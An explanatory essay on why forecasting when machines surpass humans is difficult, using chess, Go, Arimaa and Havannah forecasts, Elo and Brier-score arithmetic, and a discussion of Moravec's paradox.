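# Why it is hard to predict which tasks machines will beat humans at

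## What does it mean for a machine to beat humans at a task?

The difficulty of a task for machines is the amount of invention, labour and computing power needed before a program does the task as well as a person. Researchers and commentators have tried to predict this difficulty since the first chess programs of the 1950s, for games, exams and whole occupations, and have both underestimated and overestimated it. Computers took longer to beat humans at chess than the pioneers of computing expected. The board game Go took less time than at least one prediction suggested. In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut thought that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at it, as a New York Times writer later recalled in an article carried by the Deccan Herald. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom the essay *Where The Falling Einstein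 Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes as an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

To explain how somebody who knew the game well could make an error of that size, we first need to define some terms, because "a computer beats humans" is a much vaguer phrase than it looks.

### Contests with a score, and work without one

Go is a human-contrived domain, meaning a contest or test that people made up, with fixed rules and a score. Other examples are chess, a mathematics olympiad, and a written exam with a marking key. Benchmarks are too; these are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. The task in these domains doesn't change. Lee Sedol played the same game in 2016 that Hut had in mind in 1997, and anyone who knows the rules can check who won.

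Medicine and law have no single score for ranking practitioners, let alone for comparing a machine with them. The essay *Everyone is above average* notes that a doctor may have to diagnose patients, treat them, give advice, fill out expense reports and oversee the office staff, and that hardly any doctor will be equally good at all of these. The work also changes as new drugs arrive and legislatures amend statutes. A professional entry exam is a human-contrived domain even though the profession is open-ended, so a person or machine can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer.

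Researchers sometimes measure how well AI systems do open-ended work by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure is useful, but someone has to specify the tasks beforehand and grade the results afterwards, which turns that part of open-ended work back into a benchmark.

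### Which humans

Even inside a human-contrived domain, "beats humans" is incomplete until the speaker says which humans, under which conditions and by which measure.

Chess shows how much hangs on the choice of humans, since chess players have a good scale for skill. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which a difference in points gives an expected score. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

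E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives E = 0.76, or odds of about 3:1. A lead of 400 points gives E = 0.91, which is 10:1. The expected score is a share of the points and should not be read as a chance of winning: a player who scores 76 points in a hundred games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn the other 48.

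On this scale, human players range from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest rating on record in 2020, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects the history of progress in AI. The span from a human beginner to the best human is called the human range. With a gap of 2082 points, the formula predicts that the beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games. Nobody has tested the formula on a gap that large, but the order of magnitude shows how wide the range is. Human ability also varies widely outside chess. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that the fastest runners are several times faster than mediocre ones. It suggests that for cognitive tasks the distance from mediocre ability to genius is many times the distance below mediocre, though it leaves open how common such large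 differences are.

When human skill at a task varies widely, a machine has to improve a lot between its first respectable result and beating the champion. According to AI Impacts, chess programs entered the human range by 1957, though it doesn't much trust its sources for that date, and surpassed the best players in 2006, about 49 years later. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Go programs took about twenty years to progress from losing to children, even with a large handicap in the programs' favor, to beating everyone.

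While machines are overtaking people at a task, it can be true both that they have beaten humans and that they have not, depending on which humans are meant. By the end of 1968 the chess program Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1529, slightly above the United States Chess Federation average of about 1500. Rebel (1998), the website of a much stronger Dutch commercial program, reported that the program had scored 69.4% from 1991 to 1997 in a yearly tournament of people against machines, the best result of any program listed. Its makers would not use that result to predict how it would do against the very best players. The human entrants had an average rating of about 2400, and the makers saw "a world of difference" between them and players such as Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, or Viswanathan Anand, ranked second.

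### Under which conditions

When the chess program Rebel played Anand on the Italian island of Ischia in July 1998, the winner changed with the time allowed. They played eight games at three speeds. Rebel won the four games with five minutes for each player 3–1, and the two with fifteen minutes each 1½–½. Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998) reports that Anand ran out of time in one of the fifteen-minute games, and that in the other he was a pawn up and well placed when lack of time forced him to settle for a draw. The last two games were at normal tournament speed, with hours for each player. Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) reports that Anand won these 1½–½, with one win and one draw.

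Rebel won 5–3 overall, and that was the score that got the publicity. Rebel's *Press releases* includes an extract from an announcement by AMD, which made the computer's processor, that a PC anyone can buy had trounced the world's second-best player. But the total depended on how many games were played at each speed. Six of the eight games were fast. With six slow games and two fast ones, the same scoring rates would have given Anand the match by 5–3. Two slow games are weak evidence, and an international master whose analysis appears among the same extracts thought that Rebel even had some winning chances in the one it drew. Still, the Ischia match can't support a claim that a PC was better than Anand at chess unless the claim specifies the speed of play.

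Short games favour the program because it searches a vast number of positions every second, so time pressure does not make it miss a two-move trick. A person needs time to check for such tricks, and more time to work out a long plan whose purpose lies too many moves ahead for the program's search to reach. A person with hours on the clock can do both, and people seem to have held out even longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move.

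Hardware, including its cost, is another condition. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on specially designed hardware, against 200,000 for Rebel on an ordinary PC, according to Rebel's figures. A forecaster could therefore have been right about whether a computer could beat the world champion in 1997 but wrong about whether a computer from a shop could.

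Whether a machine has beaten humans also depends on how each side could prepare and what tools it had. Rebel's makers thought it a huge disadvantage that Anand could buy the previous version and practise against it. They wrote special software that played in a different style and steered the game towards the kinds of position that suit computers. Kasparov complained that IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, while he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones. Every benchmark comparison likewise depends on how many attempts the system gets at each problem, how much computing it may use, whether it may search the web or run code, and whether the people had the same help.

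### By which measure

Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and lost the match 4–2. In the rematch of May 1997 it won by 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Many people date the defeat of humans at chess to that week. AI Impacts points out that the result does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, in the sense of having a higher rating than Kasparov. By rating, on the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, the change came in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 and the best human rating, Kasparov's, at 2851. (The ratings come from separate lists for programs and for people, so even this date has some play in it.)

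A crossing point is the date when the best machine first does better than a stated human standard under stated conditions, and chess has at least five of them.

| Human standard | Conditions and measure | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Average rated American player | Rating from tournament play | 1968 |
| World champion | One official game at fast speed | 1994 |
| World champion | One game at tournament speed | 1996 |
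| World champion | Six-game match at tournament speed | 1997 |
| Highest-rated human | Rating lists | 2006 |

A 1990 prediction that computers would overtake the best human in 2000 would have been too late judged by three of these rows and too early judged by the last. Nobody can call a forecast wrong unless the forecaster has said which row they meant.

### From one win to dominance

A six-game match is weak evidence of which side is stronger. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each will still win 39% of their six-game matches, and only 23% of the matches will end in a tie. A one-point margin, such as Deep Blue's, is common between equal players.

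In games with dice, the weaker player can win by luck. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Its creator, Hans Berliner, analyzed the games and concluded that Villa had played better but the program had been luckier with the dice. The program had missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the correct play almost every time.

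Dominance is a stricter standard than a bare crossing. It requires a lead so large and steady that the best humans lose nearly every fair contest. The Elo formula helps to distinguish the two. Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov in 2006 corresponds to an expected score of 57%, at which a human champion would still win or draw many games. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558, which is 676 points above the human record and corresponds to an expected score of 98%. Machines went from leading at chess to dominating it at some point between those two dates.

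A reversal is the opposite movement, in which humans regain the lead at an unchanged task after machines have dominated it. This definition deliberately excludes the matches that humans drew with chess programs after Deep Blue, because machines did not yet dominate chess. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003. The definition also excludes the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon's 5–1 win over the program Komodo in 2020. Machines dominated chess by then, but Komodo started each game without a knight, which made it a different task.

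A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation need not coincide with any crossing point. Systems may pass the average human score long before a benchmark saturates, and a test that is easy for people may saturate without any system outscoring them.

### Scoring the forecasters

Forecasts need a measure too. For forecasts that come as probabilities, the usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

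B = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who says 80% ten times and is right eight times averages 0.16.

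That last forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But if half the events on a list happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated too, and their answers don't help anyone tell which events will happen. The Brier score is therefore a better guide than calibration to whether forecasts carry information.

"Maybe a hundred years" can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probability. Someone who in 1997 had given a 5% chance that a program would beat a Go champion in an even match within twenty years would have scored 0.90 on that question, close to the worst possible. But events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty, so we can't tell from a single miss whether a forecaster was bad or unlucky. We would need a series of forecasts on several games with known outcomes.

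## How well did people predict which games machines would win?

There is such a series of forecasts for board games. Hardly any included probabilities, but many included dates, and some had money staked on them.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He had written the speech with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to look for solutions when a complete calculation would take too long. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length, and it contains little evidence for the chess prediction. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several others could handle the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that successful heuristic programs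 were still very few.

Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true, but he never counted it as a failure. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the reference in the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon answered that he regarded his predictions as highly successful futurology and would make them again for the same reasons. Perhaps he meant that he had been right about the direction of progress.

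Other AI researchers were just as confident ten years later, and some lost money betting against a chess player. In 1968 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, lost a game at a party to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls thinking this was utter nonsense, having easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier. He offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, immediately took half of McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert, another leading AI researcher, joined later for £250 and would have preferred a five-year bet. A chess programmer put in another £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250.

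Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ with moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for its search to find. He lost only the fourth game, in which he dropped this strategy to see what would happen. McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter saying that he didn't mind losing. He had been wrong about the method as well as the date. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and he was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force, meaning programs that examine enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them.

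Levy won a second bet, for $1,000, which covered the next five years. In 1989 he finally lost a match, 4–0, to Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, and he had predicted that score too.

Levy's record on the world championship is harder to judge. In *The Games Computers Play* (HuffPost UK, 2016), he writes that his 1986 article *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. If so, he was exactly right. But a 1993 newsgroup discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, includes a summary of a book Levy co-wrote in 1991, which gives different dates. According to the summary, in 1986 he extended a graph of program ratings from 1967 to 1985, and the line reached the world champion's level in 1994. That is compatible with 1997 if he allowed a few years between reaching that level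 and winning a match. Both dates are harder to reconcile with 2014, his answer to a 1989 survey on the same question.

The best single record of expert opinion on chess is a survey taken at the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton. It asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would beat the world champion. The median guess was about 2000 and the mean was 2005, leaving out at least one person who answered "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, said 1994. If beating the champion meant winning a match, which happened in 1997, the median was only three years late, a good result for a forecast made eight years ahead. If it meant having a higher rating, which happened in 2006, the median was six years early and the mean one year early.

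Other forecasts from those years were wrong in both directions. Keene reported in *Computer slayer* (1989) that Hans Berliner, whose backgammon program had beaten Villa, had predicted that computers would outplay the world chess champion within four years. Kasparov instead underestimated computers. When a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Deep Thought did it ten months later. He then told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he didn't think any computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century, but he lost to Deep Blue eight years later.

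Knowing more about the problem could make a forecast worse. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey. In the newsgroup discussion of March 1993 he changed his estimate to 2010–2020, because he had spent a couple of years trying and failing to make his program judge isolated passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes falls, and his program couldn't search deeply enough to tell which would happen. The weakness was real, but Hyatt had no way of knowing how many such weaknesses a program could have and still beat Kasparov. Another contributor, Don Wedding, guessed that a machine would win a single game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 2020. A machine did win a game in 1996, but it won a match in 1997.

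### Go

By 1997 a sensible person could have learned from chess that people had expected too much of computers. That year Piet Hut estimated that it would take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. His reason, according to the Deccan Herald, was that a reasonably intelligent person who learned Go could beat all existing programs within a few months. This fairly described how far the programs had to go, but not how fast they were improving. After Lee Sedol's defeat, Hut wrote that he had been way off.

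Levy was wrong about Go too. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, but afterwards he often said that the world champion was safe until about 2035. In his HuffPost article he gives two reasons. Go has a very large number of possible moves, and strong players often can't explain why a move is good. They will say that one side's stones have "better shape", which other strong players understand but no programmer can turn into code. Levy argued that programmers can't make rapid progress if they can't get this knowledge from experts.

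Go experts could not fully explain how they chose their moves, but DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, did not need them to when it built AlphaGo. It trained neural networks, which are programs that adjust themselves to fit examples, on millions of moves from games between people, and then had AlphaGo improve by playing against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had thought this would take about another ten years. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* gives the same figure for AI researchers.

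DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, together with a match against Lee Sedol in March. Experts had to forecast only about six weeks ahead and had the records of five full games to study, but most still predicted the wrong winner.

Lee expected to win 5–0, or at worst 4–1. He assumed DeepMind had updated the program several times since October, but thought four or five months was too short a time for it to challenge him. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016) collects forecasts from before the match. Lee Changho and Ke Jie, two of the strongest players in the world, also picked Lee to win. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved checkers, expected the human to win too. He reasoned from chess, where machines started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion, though he allowed that AlphaGo might get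 there within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Hers is the only forecast here that we can score, and its Brier score is 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing about Go would get by giving each side even odds.

The crowd agreed with the professionals. On the evening before the match, 75–85% of voters in most polls expected Lee to win. In a Go forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo, and the rest were undecided. These shares aren't estimates of Lee's chances, because if every voter had thought he had a 60% chance, all of them would have voted for him.

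The people who expected Lee to win had studied AlphaGo's games closely. Myungwan Kim, a professional of the highest rank, thought it played well locally but had trouble accounting for how different parts of the board affected each other. The programmer Rémi Coulom found a possible cause in its design. AlphaGo's network had twelve layers, each combining information from nearby points. The first layer reached two points in every direction and the other eleven reached one point each, so information could travel at most 13 points. A Go board is 19 points wide, so when the network judged a position on one edge, it could not take account of a fight on the opposite edge.

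But all of this was about the program that had played in October. A few people tried to work out how fast it was improving. Uberdude, posting in the same forum thread as sparky314, noted that AlphaGo had apparently gone from around the level of a good amateur in February 2015 to that of a very strong European player eight months later. He expected diminishing returns but wondered how strong it would be after another five months. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* listed ways Google could strengthen it by March, such as training one of its networks on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. Chris Maddison, a member of DeepMind's team, told Haikara in *Behind scenes Google DeepMind challenge match* that they had known AlphaGo's strength in October from its games with Fan Hui but did not know how it now compared with a player as strong as Lee.

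AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo won the fifth. In May 2017, AlphaGo also won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

### Two inventors bet against machines

Christian Freeling and Omar Syed each invented a game, argued that it would be hard for programs, and offered money to anyone who could prove them wrong by a certain date. Unlike people who make forecasts about chess or Go, they could choose the rules, so their challenges come close to an experiment on whether people can tell in advance what will be difficult for a machine.

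In Freeling's game, Havannah, players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and the first to complete a ring, a chain between two corners or a chain touching three sides wins. In the summer of 2002 he offered €1,000 for a program that could beat him even once in ten games within a decade, on a board with ten cells along each side. He explains on his website, MindSports, why he thought the game would be hard for programs. The pieces don't move and nobody captures anything, so a program can't count pieces to get a rough idea of who is winning, as it can in chess. People, however, understand the goals at once.

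Freeling bet that the best program of 2012 would not win even one game out of ten against him. To be confident of that, he had to expect the program to be far weaker than he was, which is a much stronger claim than that he would still be the better player. If a program has the same chance p of winning each game, the probability that it wins none of the ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops below one half once p exceeds 6.7%. By the Elo formula, a 6.7% chance corresponds to a gap of about 460 rating points. To be 90% sure of keeping his money, Freeling needed a lead of about 790 points.

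Three programs played Freeling for the challenge in October 2012. He won seven of the ten games but lost the challenge, according to the match report on MindSports. A 7–3 score corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points. He had been right that programmers would struggle to describe a good Havannah position, but programs that use the Monte Carlo method don't need such a description. They play many partly random games from the current position to the end and choose the moves that win most often. Freeling had seen these programs improve on smaller boards, and then gradually on larger ones.

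Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa in 2002 in response to Kasparov's defeat. He wanted a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set and enjoy as much as chess, but that would be harder for programs. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020. The rules on the Arimaa website required the program to run on an ordinary computer and to play at least three games against each of three human defenders. The organisers were confident that people would keep the lead "for years to come".

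Each side in Arimaa has sixteen pieces, from strongest to weakest: an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. In one turn, a player can make up to four steps with one or more pieces. Each step moves a piece to an adjacent square. A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. A piece next to a stronger enemy can't move unless a friendly piece is beside it. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap is removed from the board if no friendly piece is next to it. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

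Because Arimaa allows four steps in a turn, a player has an average of about 17,000 legal moves, according to Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*. A program that examined every move and every reply would have to look at 17,000², or 289 million, positions, and one more move would bring this to about five trillion. People can still plan ahead and recognise familiar patterns, because most of the board looks the same after a turn. Captures are also somewhat harder to make than in chess, and many positions call for slow manoeuvring, in which a search finds few clear gains or losses to guide it.

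For eleven years the results agreed with Syed. These are the scores that the Arimaa website lists for the yearly challenge:

| Year | Games won by humans | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8 | 0 |
| 2005 | 7 | 1 |
| 2006 | 8 | 1 |
| 2007 | 8 | 1 |
| 2008 | 9 | 0 |
| 2009 | 7 | 2 |
| 2010 | 6 | 3 |
| 2011 | 8 | 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | 7 | 2 |
| 2015 | 2 | 7 |

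In 2015 David Wu's program Sharp won the prize. Wu writes that the result was "to everyone's surprise", and he includes himself.

Sharp worked much like a strong chess program. Wu's main achievement was finding which of the 17,000 moves were worth considering. He trained part of the program on thousands of expert games to rank the legal moves by how likely an expert was to play them. In 81% of positions, the expert's move was in the top 1% of this ranking, or roughly the first 170 moves. The ranking was too slow to use more than one move deep, so for 2015 he wrote faster rules that picked out about 3% of the legal moves and rarely missed an important one. The number of legal moves had been a poor guide to difficulty because nearly all of them were useless.

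Machines won at Arimaa and Havannah using different methods. Wu reports that other programmers had tried Monte Carlo search in Arimaa without much success, while Freeling doubted that conventional search would do well in Havannah. Even a forecaster who knew of both methods would have had to guess which one suited each game.

### How a flat score can hide progress

Arimaa programs won seven match games in 2015. The earlier match scores alone gave little reason to expect this, because the programs had won two, three, one, three, one and two games from 2009 to 2014, with no upward trend.

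To see how much stronger the winning program was, we can turn the Elo formula around. If a player scores a share s of the points, the estimated rating lead is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

In 2014 Sharp won 2 of its 9 games against the human defenders, which put it about 218 Elo points below them (400 × log₁₀(2/7) = −217.6). In 2015 it won 7 of 9, which by the same calculation put it about 218 points above them. This swing of 435 points is close to the gain of around 400 that Wu estimated for that year from games between versions of Sharp.

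They are closer than we should expect from matches of only nine games. If one game in 2015 had gone the other way, the swing would have been 338 points (at 6–3) or 579 points (at 8–1). The standard error of the difference between two such matches is about 200 points. The human defenders also varied from year to year.

The program may also have changed. Wu doesn't say which program played the 2014 match, but he says the title of best Arimaa program had been changing hands since 2009. If a rival of Sharp played in 2014, the 435 points are the difference between two programs rather than one program's improvement.

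The figure of 400 is open to doubt because Wu measured it at very fast speeds and against earlier versions of Sharp, which shared many of its habits. He would have preferred to test against a variety of strong opponents. Sharp's rating on the Arimaa website at the speed of the match rose from 2172 in 2014 to 2487 in 2015, a gain of 315 points. A program that starts 218 points behind and gains 315 ends up 97 points ahead, and should win between five and six games out of nine. That fits Wu's view that Sharp probably needed some luck to win seven.

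Even a gain of 315 points in a year is large, and Sharp had been improving for years before that. Wu estimates that it gained about 200 points going into the 2014 competition. How could the match scores stay flat? The main reason lies in the shape of the Elo curve, which is nearly level when one side is much weaker and steep when the sides are close:

| Program's rating compared with the humans | Expected wins in nine games |
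|---|---|
| 600 points lower | 0.3 |
| 400 points lower | 0.8 |
| 200 points lower | 2.2 |
| Equal | 4.5 |
| 200 points higher | 6.8 |

A program that improves from 600 rating points behind its human opponents to 400 behind is much stronger, and would beat its old version three times out of four. But in a nine-game match against the humans, it can expect to score only half a game more, which is too little to detect because luck alone moves the score by about a game in either direction. When the program improves from 200 points behind to 200 ahead, its expected score in the same match rises by nearly five games.

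Pooling several years of results reveals some of the hidden progress. From 2004 to 2008 the programs won 3 of 43 games, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 450 points. From 2009 to 2014 they won 12 of 54, a gap of about 218 points. Someone who made this calculation in 2014 would have seen that humans had lost about half their lead, but would still have had to guess that most of another year's work would go into a single program and that it would succeed.

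A match score also depends on how well the humans play. Arimaa was twelve years old in 2014, and its best players were probably still learning how to play it. If the humans and the programs improve at the same rate, the score doesn't change.

Wu was better placed than anyone to see the win coming. He knew how much stronger Sharp was than its earlier versions, and shortly before the challenge it had won 28 of 30 games in the preliminary matches against human players. Looking back, he found the result "not entirely surprising". But he couldn't judge from Sharp's improvement how close it was to the best human players. DeepMind's team had the same problem before the match with Lee Sedol.

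### Which way the errors ran

If a forecast named a date, we can compare that date with the crossing point. The chess dates below refer to matches, as in the first section's table.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997, 30 years later |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | Program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989, 11 years later |
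| Berliner | By 1989 | Program outplays chess champion by 1993 | 1997, 4 years later |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Program beats chess champion in 2010–2020 | 1997, at least 13 years earlier |
| Hut | 1997 | Program beats humans at Go around 2097 or later | 2016, at least 80 years earlier |
| Levy | After 1994 | Program at Go champion's level around 2035 | 2016, about 19 years earlier |

Machines took longer to win at chess than early forecasts predicted, but they won at Go sooner than expected. They also did better than expected at Arimaa, where the program Sharp won the prize five years before it was due to expire, and at Havannah, where programs beat Freeling three times although he had thought they couldn't beat him once.

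This pattern may be misleading because these forecasts are not a random sample. Johnson went back to Hut after AlphaGo's win because Hut had made a striking prediction in 1997. Inventors who offer prizes to programmers expect machines to fail, so they can only be wrong if machines win sooner than they expected. Levy made the same kind of bet in 1968 and won. If he had invented chess, we might be citing him as evidence that people can design games that resist computers.

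The shift from too much optimism to too much pessimism makes sense given what people had seen. In 1957 Simon knew of a few programs that did things no machine had done before, but he had no experience of how long it takes to get from a first success to a champion. Forty years later Hut had seen plenty of Go programs, and they all played badly. Both extrapolated from what they had seen. A forecaster who had learned from Simon's mistake to multiply every estimate by four would have come closer on chess but done even worse than Levy on Go.

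## Does a task's difficulty for people tell us its difficulty for machines?

Most of the forecasters in the last section judged a game by how well programs were playing it. They could also have asked how hard the game was for people, such as how many years of study it takes to master. But AI researchers learned long ago that this is an unreliable guide to how long machines will need. Two of them offered rules of thumb to replace it, but these rules often give opposite answers.

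The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People call this Moravec's paradox, and now often state it more broadly, as the rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. For example, a chess-playing robot can find a move that beats a grandmaster more easily than it can pick up the piece.

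Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it already or will be able to soon. One of his examples was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, the kind of perception that Moravec had thought very difficult for machines.

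Ng didn't explain why the limit should be one second, but his account of how the software learned suggests a reason. Somebody had to show it examples with the right answers attached, and a program that labels photos needed tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At one second per photo, one person could label 100,000 in 28 hours. If each example took an hour, the same number would take about fifty working years.

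But the examples may already exist, even for tasks that people do slowly. AlphaGo could learn from records of human games, no matter how long the players had thought about each move. So Ng's rule gives no reason to think that slow tasks are safe from machines. It also covers only mental tasks, so it doesn't conflict with Moravec's claim about walking.

### Moravec's explanation

Moravec thought people misjudge which abilities are difficult because of how those abilities evolved. In his account, the large parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement contain a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. People see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people have not yet mastered it. Moravec wrote that it isn't very difficult in itself, but "it just seems so when we do it". He called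 reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it worked only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supported it.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a task that is hard for people and easy for machines. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation in the brain to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People have to concentrate hard to keep the water still, whereas an abacus has no turbulence to suppress. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* says that the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. It puts chess somewhere in the middle, because judging a position involves complex patterns, which people recognise fairly well. Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips to beat Kasparov narrowly.

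If this is right, the effort a task takes us mainly reflects how well evolution equipped us for it.

### The tasks nobody mentions

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody had ever tested the paradox. He writes that a test would require taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Researchers who say the paradox matches their experience are thinking of tasks that interest researchers, which are a peculiar sample.

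Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright a picture is. Programmers deal with thousands of these every day, but nobody writes about them. Many other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and few serious researchers study them because work on them makes no progress. Tasks get attention when people and machines differ in how well they do them. Football is interesting because people have shown that it can be done, and web search is interesting because machines do it much better than people.

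A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each cell of a two-by-two table, and researchers notice only 5 of the 25 in each of the cells where people and machines agree:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 noticed | 25 tasks, all noticed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all noticed | 25 tasks, 5 noticed |

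For a table like this, the correlation is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of tasks easy for both, d the number hard for both, and b and c the numbers in the other two cells. For all 100 tasks, r = 0, so knowing that a task is hard for people tells us nothing about machines. For the 60 that researchers notice, r = (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / 900 = −0.67. Of the 30 noticed tasks that are hard for people, 25 are easy for machines, and anyone who went by these would think they had found a law. Even if researchers noticed 15 of the 25 in each neglected cell, the correlation would still be −0.25.

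This shows that the paradox could appear true even if it is false. It doesn't show that the real correlation is zero, and it is not clear that the correlation has a definite value, because nobody has a list of all tasks. Whoever draws one up has to decide whether to count each multiplication as a separate task or all of them as one. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about something narrower, such as the work people are paid to do.

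Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind 1970s programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains like chess, where someone can write down all the rules, but fail quickly in the real world. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider easy for people and hard for machines. If so, reasoning in general was never easy for machines. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it. This objection shares a premise with Moravec, who had said that human reasoning depends on those abilities.

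### A stronger version of the argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, makes a better case for the paradox than Moravec did. He accepts that a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining the cats in a photograph. He also thinks Moravec's explanation is inadequate as it stands, because basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers are far better than people at exchanging information with each other.

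Erdil first argues that evolution can't have stored a billion years of visual experience in our genes in any detail. Storing the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. But genes can contain a design for a brain that learns to see quickly from little data, and Erdil thinks people still have an advantage over machines in learning this way.

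In addition to a skill being old, he requires that being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication doesn't meet the second, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the others around it communicate badly.

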